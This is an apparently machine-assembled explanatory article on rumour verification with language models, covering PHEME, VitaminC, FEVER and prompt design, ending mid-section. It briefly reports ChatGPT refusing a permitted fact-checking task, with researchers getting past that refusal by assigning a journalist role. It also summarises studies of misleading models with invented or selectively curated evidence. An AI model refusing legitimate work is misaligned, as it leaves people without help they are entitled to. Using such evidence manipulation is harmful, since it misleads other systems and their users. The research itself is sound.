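# Rumour verification with large language models: benchmark tests, field evidence and the cost of wrong verdicts

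## What it means to verify a rumour from evidence

Rumour verification is the task of deciding whether an unconfirmed statement that people are sharing is true, false or still impossible to settle. Journalists and professional fact-checkers do this by hand. They look for sources, judge how far to trust each one, and compare what they find with the statement. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, report that checking one claim can take a professional several hours or days. Computer scientists have tried for more than a decade to automate parts of this work. They now mostly use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Users of the social network X also ask chatbots directly whether a post is true.

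### Rumours and claims

Most researchers do not use "rumour" to mean something untrue, though many people and some computer science papers do. Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2017), in *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, define a rumour as circulating information that is unverified at the time of posting. It may later prove true, partly false or wholly false, or it may never be resolved. In November 2014, people passed on a story that the Bern Museum of Fine Arts would accept a collection kept by the son of a Nazi-era art dealer, and another that the singer Prince would play a secret show in Toronto that night. Both stories were rumours while they circulated, although the museum did take the collection and Prince did not play.

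The definition therefore concerns what people knew at a certain moment, which makes new rumours harder to verify than old ones. For a long-standing rumour, such as the story that Barack Obama is Muslim, a system can draw on years of discussion, whereas a rumour that starts in breaking news involves new names and places, and often there is no reliable report to check it against.

A claim is a factual statement that somebody could check. "I woke up at 7 am today", an example from Guo and colleagues, is not a claim in this sense because nobody can collect evidence for it. "Cubist art is beautiful" is not one either, because it is a matter of taste. A rumour often contains several claims. During the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney, a Twitter user posted that the city's airspace had not closed and that police had not arrested a second suspect. Both claims deny rumours that were circulating at the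 time, so the post can be true when the rumours are false. A verdict here means the label that a person or a model gives to a claim.

### Four steps from post to verdict

Zubiaga and colleagues divide rumour handling into four steps, and the October 2014 attack in Ottawa illustrates each one. A gunman killed a soldier at the National War Memorial, then opened fire inside the Parliament building. That morning, people also spread reports of a shooting near the Rideau Centre, a shopping mall.

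The first step is detection, in which a system marks each post in a stream as a rumour or not. PHEME, a set of Twitter threads that journalists labelled by hand, contains posts from that day, and *RAAR* (2026) prints some of them. Posts about the Rideau Centre are labelled "rumour", while a post about the lockdown of City Hall is not. Language models detect rumours badly when the prompt is simple. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) reports tests in which they recognised between 16% and 42% of PHEME's rumours, depending on the event, and correctly marked 78% to 92% of the other posts as non-rumours. One likely reason they miss so many rumours is that a single short post seldom shows whether anyone had confirmed its content when it appeared.

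The next step is tracking, in which the system gathers later posts about the same rumour and discards those that merely share its words. For the Obama rumour, it should keep a post saying that Obama does seem to be Muslim and discard one saying that he had a meeting with Muslims.

Stance classification then sorts the collected posts by whether they support, deny, query or only comment on the rumour. Stance can hint at the truth. In a study of 14 rumours from 2010, which Zubiaga and colleagues summarise, over 95% of the posts about true rumours affirmed them, while 38% of the posts about false rumours were denials. But those figures include posts written after the facts came out. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, looked separately at the time before a rumour's resolution and found that users then tend to support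 every rumour, true or false, so stance is least useful in the period when a verdict would help most.

The last step, veracity classification, labels the rumour true, false or unverified. A system can base the label on the posts and their stances, or on outside sources such as news reports. Verifying a rumour from evidence means using outside text for this step. A person has usually done the earlier steps by choosing the rumour and typing it in.

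### What the model does with a prompt

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Given some text, it writes a continuation piece by piece. Developers train chatbots further so that they normally continue a question with a useful answer. The text a person gives the model is called the prompt. It sets the task for that one exchange and supplies the material the answer should rest on, but it does not change the model itself.

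*Assessing the Reasoning Abilities of ChatGPT in the Context of Claim Verification* (Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example. Its prompt tells the model to act as an expert journalist and classify a rumour as true or false using only the evidence provided. The rumour is that the black box of the Germanwings plane that crashed in the Alps in 2015 shows a pilot was locked out of the cockpit. The evidence is a news report in which an official describes one of the pilots knocking lightly on the cockpit door and later pounding on it. The model writes a verdict and a justification. The prompt assigns the journalist role because the ChatGPT versions of the time usually refused to answer without it.

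Researchers call this a zero-shot prompt because it gives instructions but no worked examples. A chain-of-thought prompt also asks the model to write out its reasoning, sometimes after a few worked examples. The prompt tells the model to use only the evidence, but nothing in the program enforces this. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues saw few signs of outside facts in the model's explanations, but it still used common sense, which they thought reasonable and necessary.

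### "Supported" and "true"

This research uses two sets of labels. "Supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" describe how a claim relates to a particular piece of text, while "true", "false" and "unverified" describe whether a rumour was true, as far as anyone knew when it was labelled.

In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) write the label as rel(c, s), where c is the claim and s is a sentence of evidence. Replacing s with another sentence may change the correct label, but it doesn't change whether c is true.

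*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) used a strict version of the rule to label its 185,445 claims. Labellers had to judge whether the selected Wikipedia sentences alone gave strong reason to believe a claim, or stronger reason to think it false. Under this guideline, the claim "Shakira is Canadian" should be labelled "not enough information" if the only evidence is a sentence that calls her a Colombian singer. Most readers would answer "refuted", but a person can hold two citizenships.

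The 2014 Ottawa shooting shows how a claim can be supported by evidence and still be false. Fortune's *Canadian soldier shot outside parliament in Ottawa* (2014) reports that police at first spoke of three separate shootings, and that their tweet that morning placed one incident near the Rideau Centre. Given that tweet as evidence, the correct label for the claim "There was a shooting near the Rideau Centre" is "supported". At 1:45 that afternoon the police issued a statement, which PBS NewsHour's *Only one gunman in Ottawa attack, Canadian police confirm* (2014) reproduces: "Contrary to earlier reports no incident occurred near the Rideau Centre." Given that statement, the correct label is "refuted". A model that answered "supported" in the morning would have done its task correctly, but a reader who took the answer to mean "true" would have believed something false.

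Newer evidence is not always better. VitaminC, a dataset built by Schuster and colleagues, pairs claims with Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit. One sentence originally said that spayed animals tend to gain weight, but the edited version calls this a superstition "not based on fact". Given the edited version, a model must answer "supported" to the claim that weight gain in spayed animals is a myth to be marked correct. Yet veterinary research points the other way. *Possible relationship between long-term post neutering complications in dogs and caregiver burden* cites epidemiological studies in which neutered dogs of both sexes were more often overweight than intact ones, and *Identifying the target population and preventive strategies to combat feline obesity* describes rapid weight gain in cats after the operation. Schuster and colleagues want a model to follow the text it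 is given, because sources change and a model's stored knowledge goes out of date. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour may want a model that can detect when the text is wrong.

The two families give the same answer only when the evidence is accurate, up to date and complete enough to decide the matter. Guo and colleagues observe that most automated systems assume this, treating a source such as Wikipedia or search results as trustworthy and measuring truth as agreement with it. Guo and colleagues therefore prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted", and call stronger statements about the world dangerous. The German air crash prompt shows how easily researchers mix the two, because it asks for "true" or "false" when a model that keeps to the evidence can only report support or refutation. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing true and false rumours that they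 had enough evidence to settle.

The third labels do not match exactly either. "Not enough information" means this text does not decide the claim, though another text might. "Unverified" means the people who labelled the rumour could find no reliable resolution anywhere. Neither scheme covers sources that disagree, so *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of 4,568 claims that fact-checking organisations had examined, adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking.

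### Supplied evidence and search

In the Germanwings example, the researchers chose the evidence and put it in the prompt, so the example tests only whether a model can read a text and compare it with a claim. A chatbot asked about a new rumour must first find evidence, choose among sources, and recognise when there is no reliable evidence.

Finding evidence can be harder than judging a claim against it. Thorne and colleagues give the example of the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". A sentence that calls Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes it, but the claim does not mention Hawaii, so a search for the claim's words may miss that sentence. Their early system chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but for only 31.87% when it also had to produce correct evidence. When they replaced parts of the system with human answers, they found that selecting the right sentences was the most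 difficult part.

More recent figures show how much evidence helps a language model. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares several systems on 500 AVeriTeC claims. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 53.2% accuracy without evidence. InFact, a system built on the same model, reached 72.4% by searching a store of about 1,000 web articles already gathered for each claim. ClaimCheck's own system searched the live web and reached 67.0%, but it used a different model, so the gap between it and InFact can't be attributed to live search alone.

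### How researchers score verdicts

Researchers score a model by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, the answers that a dataset treats as correct. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match. Accuracy overstates a model's ability when one label is much more common than the others. If a test has 70 supported claims and 30 refuted ones, a model that answers "supported" every time, without reading anything, gets 70% accuracy.

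Precision and recall reveal the problem. Precision is the share of claims given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of claims deserving the label that receive it. For "supported", the blind model has a precision of 70 ÷ 100, or 0.70, and a recall of 70 ÷ 70, or 1. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 2 × 0.70 × 1 ÷ (0.70 + 1), or 0.82. The model finds none of the 30 "refuted" claims, so its F1 for that label is 0. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, here (0.82 + 0) ÷ 2, or 0.41.

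By comparison, a model that does read the evidence might judge 50 of the 70 supported claims and 20 of the 30 refuted claims correctly.

| | Always "supported" | Reads the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| F1 for "supported" | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| F1 for "refuted" | 0 | 0.57 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| False claims labelled "supported" | 30 | 10 |
| True claims labelled "refuted" | 0 | 20 |

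Accuracy and macro-F1 can also rank systems differently on real rumours. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) used PHEME rumours from nine events, and 44.4% of the rumours were labelled "true". Answering "true" every time would have scored 0.444 on accuracy but only 0.205 on macro-F1. The best trained model scored 0.405 on both, so it was less accurate than the fixed answer but had almost twice the macro-F1. Kochkina and her colleagues preferred macro-F1 because recognising false rumours matters more than matching the most common label.

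The last two rows of the table count the two ways a verdict can mislead, assuming that the gold labels match the facts. A wrong support labels a false claim "supported", and a wrong refutation labels a true claim "refuted". Macro-F1 does not measure which error does more harm, which depends on the case. In Ottawa, a wrong support for the Rideau Centre story would have kept people away from a safe mall, while a wrong refutation of the Parliament Hill shooting could have sent them towards a gunman.

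A model can also abstain by answering "unverified" or "not enough information", which is sometimes the correct answer. When it isn't, the test counts the abstention as a mistake, even if readers are better off without a verdict. Suppose the model that reads the evidence abstains on 20 such claims, 12 of which it would have got wrong. Its wrong verdicts drop from 30 to 18, but its accuracy also drops, from 70% to 62%, so ranking models by accuracy alone rewards guessing.

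### Where the evidence about the models comes from

Researchers have studied these verdicts in several ways, and the results do not all agree. Laboratory tests give a model a rumour or claim with supplied evidence and compare its answer with a gold label. Researchers can control these tests closely, for instance by changing one word of the evidence to see whether the verdict changes. Audits examine the tests themselves, for instance by checking whether a model could have seen the answers during training. Other studies compare models' verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers on the same claims, which include the messy wording of real disputes. Observations on X record what chatbots tell people who ask about live news, usually with search and without a readily available gold label. Experiments on readers measure whether a verdict changes what people believe or share. Documented cases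 describe what happened to particular people after a wrong verdict, and a simple calculation can estimate how many such verdicts a small error rate produces when millions of users ask.

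## How PHEME and VitaminC were built

The meaning of a model's score depends on who chose the dataset's gold labels and how. PHEME contains real rumours from Twitter, and its labels record how each story turned out. VitaminC contains claims that paid writers wrote to fit sentences from Wikipedia, and its labels record whether a given sentence supports a given claim. Researchers later built RumourEval and PHEMEPlus from PHEME. VitaminC was built to address faults in an older dataset, FEVER.

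### Collecting rumours as the news broke

Earlier researchers usually started from a rumour they already knew. To study the 2011 riots in England, for example, they could search for "London Eye fire" and collect tweets about the rumour that the London Eye was burning. This method can't find rumours that nobody has listed yet. In the first PHEME paper, Zubiaga and colleagues, most of them at the University of Warwick, started from the news event instead. They worked with journalists from Swissinfo, which *Automatically Identifying Fake News in Popular Twitter Threads* (Buntain and Golbeck, 2017) describes as part of the Swiss Broadcasting Company.

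When the journalists noticed an event that seemed likely to start rumours, they told the researchers, who began recording tweets containing its main hashtags and keywords. The recording started a little late, but it caught later retweets of the earliest posts, so the most popular of those posts still entered the collection. The team covered five big events this way: the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer shot Michael Brown in August 2014; the Ottawa shooting; the Sydney café siege; the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015; and the Germanwings crash. They added four smaller cases, each centred on a rumour they already knew about: the story about Prince in Toronto, the story about the art collection in Bern, the speculation about Vladimir Putin when he did not appear in public for ten days in March 2015, and a hoax that the footballer Michael Essien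 had Ebola.

Nobody could read all of these tweets, so the researchers kept only widely retweeted ones. The minimum was 100 retweets for most of the big events, 25 for the Germanwings crash, to get enough tweets in German, and two for the smaller cases. They justified this by their definition of a rumour, which requires wide circulation. As a result, PHEME contains almost no rumours that stayed small during a big event.

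The journalists then went through the posts on a timeline, one day at a time. They clicked a green tick for a rumour and a red cross for anything else, and they could open the replies to a post for context. They looked up unfamiliar stories on social media and the web, and gave later posts about the same story the same mark. They did this after the reporting had ended and people broadly agreed on the facts. That made the outcomes easier to establish, but it meant the journalists judged in hindsight what had been unverified at the time.

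Next they grouped the rumour posts into stories. For example, three differently worded posts about whether Putin was facing a palace coup became one story. They labelled each story true, false or unverified and, where they could, marked the tweet that settled it. In a sample of 330 threads (each a post and its replies), the median time to resolve a rumour was about 2 hours for true rumours and more than 14 hours for false ones.

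Every thread about a story carries that story's label. When researchers report the number of "rumours" in PHEME, they are counting threads. The journalists sorted 2,695 rumour threads into only 250 stories, and the 237 threads about Prince into six. The label is also the same whether a post supports or denies the story, so a model that answers "true" to a post denying the Prince rumour is marked wrong.

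### From 330 threads to 6,425

The first version of PHEME was small because the researchers wanted to study how people respond to rumours, which required labelling every reply. They paid crowd workers to record each reply's stance, how certain its author seemed, and what evidence the author gave. They could not afford this for all 2,695 threads, so they drew 330 at random, covering 140 stories. Of these threads, 159 were true, 68 false and 103 unverified. The work still took 68,247 judgments from 233 people.

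Later versions of PHEME dropped the requirement to label every reply, so they could include many more threads. Zubiaga, Liakata and Procter (2016), in *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media*, used 5,802 posts, 1,972 of them rumours, from the five big events. In 2018, Kochkina and colleagues released 6,425 threads on all nine events, containing 105,354 tweets. Of these threads, 4,023 are non-rumours and 2,402 are rumours, of which 1,067 are true, 638 false and 697 unverified.

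PHEME therefore grew mainly because researchers released more of what the journalists had already labelled. The journalists' count was higher still, at 7,507 threads. The 2018 version probably leaves out most of the German and French threads. Rumour threads fell from 190 to 61 for the Bern collection and from 332 to 238 for the Germanwings crash, while the counts for Sydney, Ottawa and Ferguson hardly changed.

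### Why testers hold back a whole event

The labels are spread very unevenly over the nine events, as the 2018 counts show.

| Event | Rumour threads | True | False | Unverified | Correct if every answer is the event's commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney siege | 522 | 382 | 86 | 54 | 382 |
| Ottawa shooting | 470 | 329 | 72 | 69 | 329 |
| Charlie Hebdo attack | 458 | 193 | 116 | 149 | 193 |
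| Ferguson unrest | 284 | 10 | 8 | 266 | 266 |
| Germanwings crash | 238 | 94 | 111 | 33 | 111 |
| Prince in Toronto | 229 | 0 | 222 | 7 | 222 |
| Putin missing | 126 | 0 | 9 | 117 | 117 |
| Bern art collection | 61 | 59 | 0 | 2 | 59 |
| Essien and Ebola | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 2,402 | 1,067 | 638 | 697 | 1,693 |

Of the 229 threads about Prince, 222 are false, and of the 284 about Ferguson, 266 are unverified. A model that recognised the event and always gave that event's most common label would get 1,693 of the 2,402 rumours (70%) right without assessing any of them. Recognising the event is easy, because a word such as "Prince" or "Ferguson" identifies it. A model trained on a random sample of threads from all the events and tested on the rest could therefore score well by learning this shortcut.

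Testers therefore train a model on all the events except one, test it on the missing event, and repeat this for each event. The trick then stops working because "true" is the most common label in the training data whichever event they leave out, so a model that always gives the most common training label answers "true" and gets only 44% right. The method is also closer to real use, since the next rumour will probably concern an event outside the training data.

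Holding back an event makes the test much harder, and harder for some events than for others. When Kochkina and colleagues tested their best model on the five big events, its accuracy was 64.5% for Ottawa but 33.8% for Ferguson, where it recognised none of the eight false rumours. Almost none of the Ferguson rumours were resolved, and the other events had given the model little practice with news like that. Holding back an event also only prevents a model from learning about it from PHEME, and a large language model's ordinary training data probably covers all nine events.

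One of the researchers behind the 2018 version, who was not a journalist, also labelled the rumours, and matched the journalists on only 60 to 65% of the stories from the five big events. This suggests that the labels depend on skill and background knowledge that a careful reader may lack, but it is weak evidence because only one person was tested, and it doesn't show who was right when the labels differed. The event trick does about as well on the same five events, with 1,281 of 1,972 threads correct (65%), although this is a share of threads and the researcher's result is a share of stories.

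### RumourEval

Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues (2017) turned part of PHEME into a public competition, RumourEval, described in *SemEval-2017 Task 8*. Teams had to label the stance of each tweet in a thread and the truth of the rumour. Eight teams entered the stance part, according to *Stance Classification for Rumour Analysis in Twitter* (2019). The set has 325 threads, of which 145 are true, 74 false and 106 unverified, and about two thirds of its 5,568 tweets are mere comments. The test portion has only 28 threads, so a single thread changes a team's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. It includes PHEME events and two new rumours, one of them about Hillary Clinton's health. In *RumourEval 2019*, Gorrell, Bontcheva and colleagues (2018) proposed a second round with Reddit posts and more languages.

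### PHEMEPlus: adding the news of the day

PHEME contains posts and replies but no collection of news articles, so it cannot be used alone to test how a model handles outside evidence. Dougrez-Lewis, Kochkina and colleagues (2022) built *PHEMEPlus* by adding articles to the 1,972 rumours from the five big events. They turned each post into a Google search and kept the top results that contained text. All but two rumours got at least one article, and none got more than ten. The searches returned only 3,817 different pages, so many articles were matched to several rumours.

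They limited every search by date, because a system that checks a rumour on the day it appears cannot use a correction published a week later. They describe the limit both as articles from before the date of the tweet and as articles that Google had indexed no later than that day. The difference could matter for one of their examples, a post from the Charlie Hebdo attack which reported that the suspects had taken a hostage and were hiding in a small industrial town northeast of Paris. The search includes "before:2015-01-09", and the hostage-taking happened on 9 January. If Google left out that day, none of the articles could have reported it.

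The date limit makes false rumours especially hard. The median false rumour in the early PHEME sample took more than 14 hours to resolve, so articles from before the post will seldom contain the correction, and early reports may repeat the mistake, as they did with the Rideau Centre story in Ottawa. PHEMEPlus also has no labels showing whether each article supports or refutes its rumour. A model that gets a rumour wrong by misreading a good article therefore receives the same score as one that correctly follows a misleading article.

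Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues also compared ways of wording the search. Searching for the whole post, without its links and user names, found pages that were slightly more relevant than those found by searching for selected words. One automatic method of shortening the Charlie Hebdo post kept the suspects and the small industrial town but left out the hostage. They judged relevance with automatic measures of similarity, though, and the scores were close (on one measure, 0.802 for the whole post and 0.777 for that method).

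They then tested whether the articles help and found that the benefit depended on the model. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models that researchers train further on labelled examples for each task. With RoBERTa, macro-F1 was 0.331 from the post alone, 0.301 from the articles alone and 0.421 from both together. With BERT, adding the articles raised the score only from 0.338 to 0.345.

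### FEVER and its give-away phrases

The other line of datasets begins with FEVER, in which the evidence is always a passage from Wikipedia. Thorne and colleagues had workers take sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages and write short claims, each containing a single fact. The workers then altered their claims, for example by negating them, making them more general or more specific, or swapping one person or thing for another. In a separate stage, workers who did not know the source sentence searched Wikipedia for evidence and chose a label. When five people labelled the same 7,506 claims, their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

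The way the workers wrote the claims often revealed the correct label. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT classifier on the claims without the evidence. It labelled 61.7% of them correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. To find out why, they ranked each phrase w for each label l by p(w, l) × log(p(l | w) ÷ p(l)), which is high when the phrase is common and the label is much more likely with it than it is overall. The top phrase for "refuted" was "did not". In the training data, 83% of its occurrences were in refuted claims, although these made up about 20% of the set. Workers who needed a false claim had often simply negated a true one. Thorne and colleagues had anticipated this and made the writing tool highlight the word "not" as a warning, but this did not solve the problem.

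Schuster and colleagues responded with a test in which each claim appears once with each label, so a model that ignores the evidence can only guess. For example, FEVER pairs the claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers with a sentence about his 13 seasons with the team, so the label is "refuted". The researchers added a claim that he did play for the Lakers and an invented sentence that he played for the Giants and no other team, a pair that is also labelled "refuted". Swapping the two evidence sentences changes both labels to "supported". The best system from the FEVER competition scored 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims and 58.7% on the new pairs.

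That drop may combine two weaknesses. The system may have relied on give-away phrases, or on prior knowledge of basketball, since the invented sentence contradicts the facts. In either case, it did not rely enough on the evidence. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to FEVER, avoided most of the phrase problem. A claim-only model reached 58% on it, barely above the 56% from always choosing the most common label.

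### CLIMATE-FEVER

FEVER's claims were also much tidier than those people make in public. *CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020) collected 1,535 claims about climate change from both scientific and sceptical websites and matched each with five Wikipedia sentences, making 7,675 pairs. Of the claims, 655 are supported, 253 are refuted, 474 lack enough information, and 153 are disputed, meaning that at least one sentence supports the claim and at least one refutes it. Annotators often disagreed about the pairs, with an agreement score of 0.334 on a scale similar to kappa. Some cases are hard because small differences may not matter. One claim says that the oceans would rise six metres if the Greenland ice sheet melted, and the climate scientists accepted a sentence with a slightly different figure as support. A classifier trained on FEVER got 77.7% of FEVER's own claims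 right but only 38.8% of the climate claims, even with the disputed ones left out.

### From a Wikipedia edit to a contrastive pair

For VitaminC, Schuster and colleagues kept the idea of giving each claim two opposing pieces of evidence, but took most of the evidence from real Wikipedia edits. They built the dataset in five steps.

1. They gathered the edits. They started from the 5,000 most-viewed articles in English Wikipedia, added the articles linked from them and those used in FEVER, and downloaded up to 500 recent revisions of each. In May 2020 they added every article related to COVID-19. This gave them about 200 million revisions.
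2. For every sentence that an editor had changed, they stored the wording before and after the edit.
3. They filtered the sentences by program. Most edits only correct grammar, wording or formatting, so they trained a BERT classifier on a small set of labelled edits and used it to pick the sentences most likely to contain a change of fact.
4. People checked 304,671 of these sentences and found a factual change in 107,056, or 35%. They rejected an edit that replaced "stringent" with "drastic", and another that only swapped the order of the numbers of deaths and recoveries.
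5. Writers composed the claims. For each factual change, they wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another for which the reverse holds. If the editor had only added or removed a fact, they wrote a single claim. If no direct contradiction was possible, they used the label "not enough information".

This produced 325,724 pairs of a claim and a real sentence, or about three for each edit. An edit with two claims and two sentences gives four pairs, but many edits allowed only one claim.

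One edit updated sales figures for the Toyota Prius. According to the old sentence, the Prius family led global hybrid sales with 4.7 million units, or 66.8% of the 7.053 million hybrids sold under the Toyota and Lexus names. The edit changed these figures to 5.264 million units and 65.4% of 8.048 million. The writers needed claims that one sentence supports and the other refutes, so they picked 5 million units and a 65.5% share as thresholds, which fall between the old and new figures.

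| Claim | With the old sentence | With the new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The Prius sold less than 5 million units, over 65.5% of Toyota's worldwide sales | Supported (4.7 million, 66.8%) | Refuted (5.264 million, 65.4%) |
| The Prius sold more than 5 million units, under 65.5% of Toyota's worldwide sales | Refuted (4.7 million, 66.8%) | Supported (5.264 million, 65.4%) |

The thresholds also stop a model from matching numbers, because neither claim repeats a figure from the sentences. The model has to work out that 5.264 is more than 5. Schuster and colleagues asked the writers not to copy exact phrases and values, because the supporting sentence would otherwise usually share more words with the claim.

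As with the claim about spayed animals, "supported" here does not mean true. Both claims leave out the word "hybrid", so they are false as statements about all of Toyota's sales, yet each counts as "supported" when paired with one of the sentences. At least one of the sentences must also contain a mistake, because the old one gives a total up to September 2014 and the new one gives a higher total up to July 2014, and a running total cannot be higher at an earlier date.

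Real edits mostly concern facts that change or that people often get wrong. About half of a sample of 100 claims concerned quantities, and about 15% of all the claims from real edits were about COVID-19. To cover more ordinary facts, Schuster and colleagues added 163,180 synthetic pairs made from FEVER. For a false FEVER claim, a writer edited the refuting sentence so that it supported the claim, and then wrote a new claim that only the original sentence supports. For a true claim, the writer did the reverse. Most synthetic claims state facts about particular people or things, such as a person's occupation or place of birth.

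Four people's labels for 2,000 VitaminC pairs agreed at a kappa of 0.71, close to FEVER's figure. In the claim-only test that had revealed a flaw in FEVER, a classifier that saw only the claims from VitaminC's real edits reached 50% accuracy, no better than always answering "supported".

### How often a classifier changes its verdict

Schuster and colleagues used contrastive pairs to test whether a model changes its verdict when a change in the evidence changes the correct answer. They trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on FEVER. With the evidence supplied, it judged 95% of FEVER's test claims correctly. But when they replaced the evidence with a nearly identical sentence that required a different verdict, it changed its answer in only 56% of cases. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%, while accuracy on FEVER fell by less than one percentage point.

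The rise from 56% to 86% is probably slightly inflated, because the pairs in this test came from FEVER claims, and VitaminC's training data includes FEVER sentences that writers had edited in much the same way. But accuracy rose similarly on the real edits, from 55% after training on FEVER alone to 86% after training on both sets. The best model, a larger version of ALBERT, still got 11% of the real pairs wrong.

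These 2021 results are for small classifiers trained for this one task and do not describe current chatbots. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on VitaminC items where the verdict depends on a number. Without extra training, the model got 91% of the items right and judged both versions of the evidence correctly in 84% of the pairs. The second measure is stricter, because a model that gives the same verdict on a claim whatever the evidence can get half of the items right but never a whole pair.

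### What each dataset can test

A program that had memorised the news perfectly and ignored any evidence it was given could do very well on PHEME, because the outcomes of the nine events are public. It could get no more than half of VitaminC's claim-evidence pairs right, because each claim comes with one sentence that supports it and another that does not. A program that relied entirely on the evidence it was given would get every VitaminC pair right if it interpreted that evidence correctly. On PHEMEPlus, it would repeat the mistakes of early news reports.

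Models use both memory and evidence, so a high score on one dataset need not mean a high score on the other. VitaminC is useful for testing whether a model notices that an official has changed a casualty figure, while PHEME is more useful for testing whether it can predict how a messy story on social media will turn out. A low score on PHEME is harder to explain, because the model may have misunderstood the post, lacked the background, or given a sensible answer that later events overturned.

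The two datasets also test abstention differently. In PHEME, 29% of the rumours are unverified, and a model has to recognise that nobody has settled them, even if most posts and reports lean one way. In VitaminC, "not enough information" applies to about a fifth of the real test pairs, and usually means that one short sentence leaves out a fact that the other version contains. A model could be very good at spotting missing facts and still be too quick to call a new rumour true or false.

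The 2,402 rumours in PHEME are also not all independent cases. The Sydney, Ottawa and Charlie Hebdo events supply 60% of them, and threads about the same story share a label, so a model that misjudges one popular story may lose dozens of points at once. VitaminC draws on more than 100,000 separate edits, so small differences between models are easier to trust there, but none of its claims was a rumour that people were spreading.

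## Laboratory tests: prompting a model with a rumour and its evidence

When a researcher supplies the evidence, a model's score depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on how well the model reads that evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, made many more mistakes on claims about climate change when the prompt asked it to explain itself before giving a verdict.

### The parts of a prompt

The Germanwings prompt from the 2024 ChatGPT study gives the model a role, an instruction about the evidence, the rumour, the evidence itself and a set of labels. The same group used a similar prompt, with important differences, in a larger test called RECV, which Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*.

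In the earlier study, the journalist role got the researchers an answer when ChatGPT would usually have refused, though the answer wasn't necessarily better. In RECV they chose a role to suit each dataset: a fact checker for VitaminC, a climate scientist for CLIMATE-FEVER and a journalist for PHEMEPlus. Every RECV prompt has a role, so the results can't show whether roles help.

The RECV prompt tells the model to use the provided evidence but omits the word "only", which the earlier prompt included. Under either wording, a model that learned the cause of the Germanwings crash in training, since it has been public since 2015, could label the black-box rumour true without using the report. Contrastive pairs such as VitaminC's can expose this because the correct verdict changes with the evidence.

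The rumour is often a whole post, and the model must find the checkable claim in it. One post in RECV expresses sympathy for the 148 passengers and crew of the Germanwings plane. The evidence is a news report that gives 144 passengers and six crew, 150 people in all, so the gold label is "refuted". A casual reader might answer "supported", because the plane did crash. RECV's labelling here is stricter than that of CLIMATE-FEVER, where climate scientists accepted a slightly different figure for sea-level rise as support.

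The evidence varies greatly in length. In RECV it averages about one sentence for VitaminC and seven to eight for the other two datasets. Whoever chooses the evidence has great influence over the verdict. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) took 250 pieces of misinformation that GPT-4.1 could recognise as such, drawn from 16 datasets including PHEME and RumourEval, and found that invented evidence did harm with these too. In a case study with GPT-5, it raised the model's belief in a false statement and changed the advice the model gave.

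Accurate evidence can lead a model to a wrong verdict if someone has selected it to mislead. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a test built from posts about six PHEME events. It has 1,090 target rumours, all false or unverified, and 4,950 pieces of evidence from threads labelled true or non-rumour. A program selects factual posts and arranges them into a feed, but it may not present the target rumour as an established fact. Models acting as analysts read the feed and only then see the rumour they have to judge. According to the paper's title, such a feed can shift what they believe.

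The last part of the prompt is the set of labels. The 2024 prompt asked for "true" or "false", and RECV asks for "supports" or "refutes", so neither lets the model answer that the evidence is insufficient. In *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification*, Bilal, Nakov and colleagues (2024) used a prompt with four options to judge whether an explanation settles a claim: the explanation shows that the claim is true, that it is false, that it is unverified, or it shows nothing relevant.

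Researchers also specify the format of the answer so that a program can read it, and a model can score lower because of formatting alone. Aarnes and Setty required the verdict in a fixed computer-readable format. With one of their prompts, the program rejected 3,599 of 6,175 answers from the small open model Qwen3-8B, although 96.8% of the rejected answers contained a readable verdict inside a longer text. Counting those verdicts as well raised accuracy from 85.7% to 90.2%.

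### Ways of asking

A zero-shot prompt contains the parts above and nothing else. Researchers can change it in three ways, separately or together.

1. They can add the sentence "Let's think step by step", which often makes a model write out intermediate steps.
2. They can add worked examples, each with a claim, its evidence and an answer with the reasoning behind it. RECV calls this manual chain of thought.
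3. They can ask for a reason before the label. RECV asks for one sentence of reasoning, followed by the word "LABEL" and the verdict.

The third change could help because each piece of text a model writes depends on all the text before it. If the model first writes that the report gives a count of 150 people and the post gives 148, it is likely to write "refutes" next. A mistake in the earlier text can also lead it to the wrong label.

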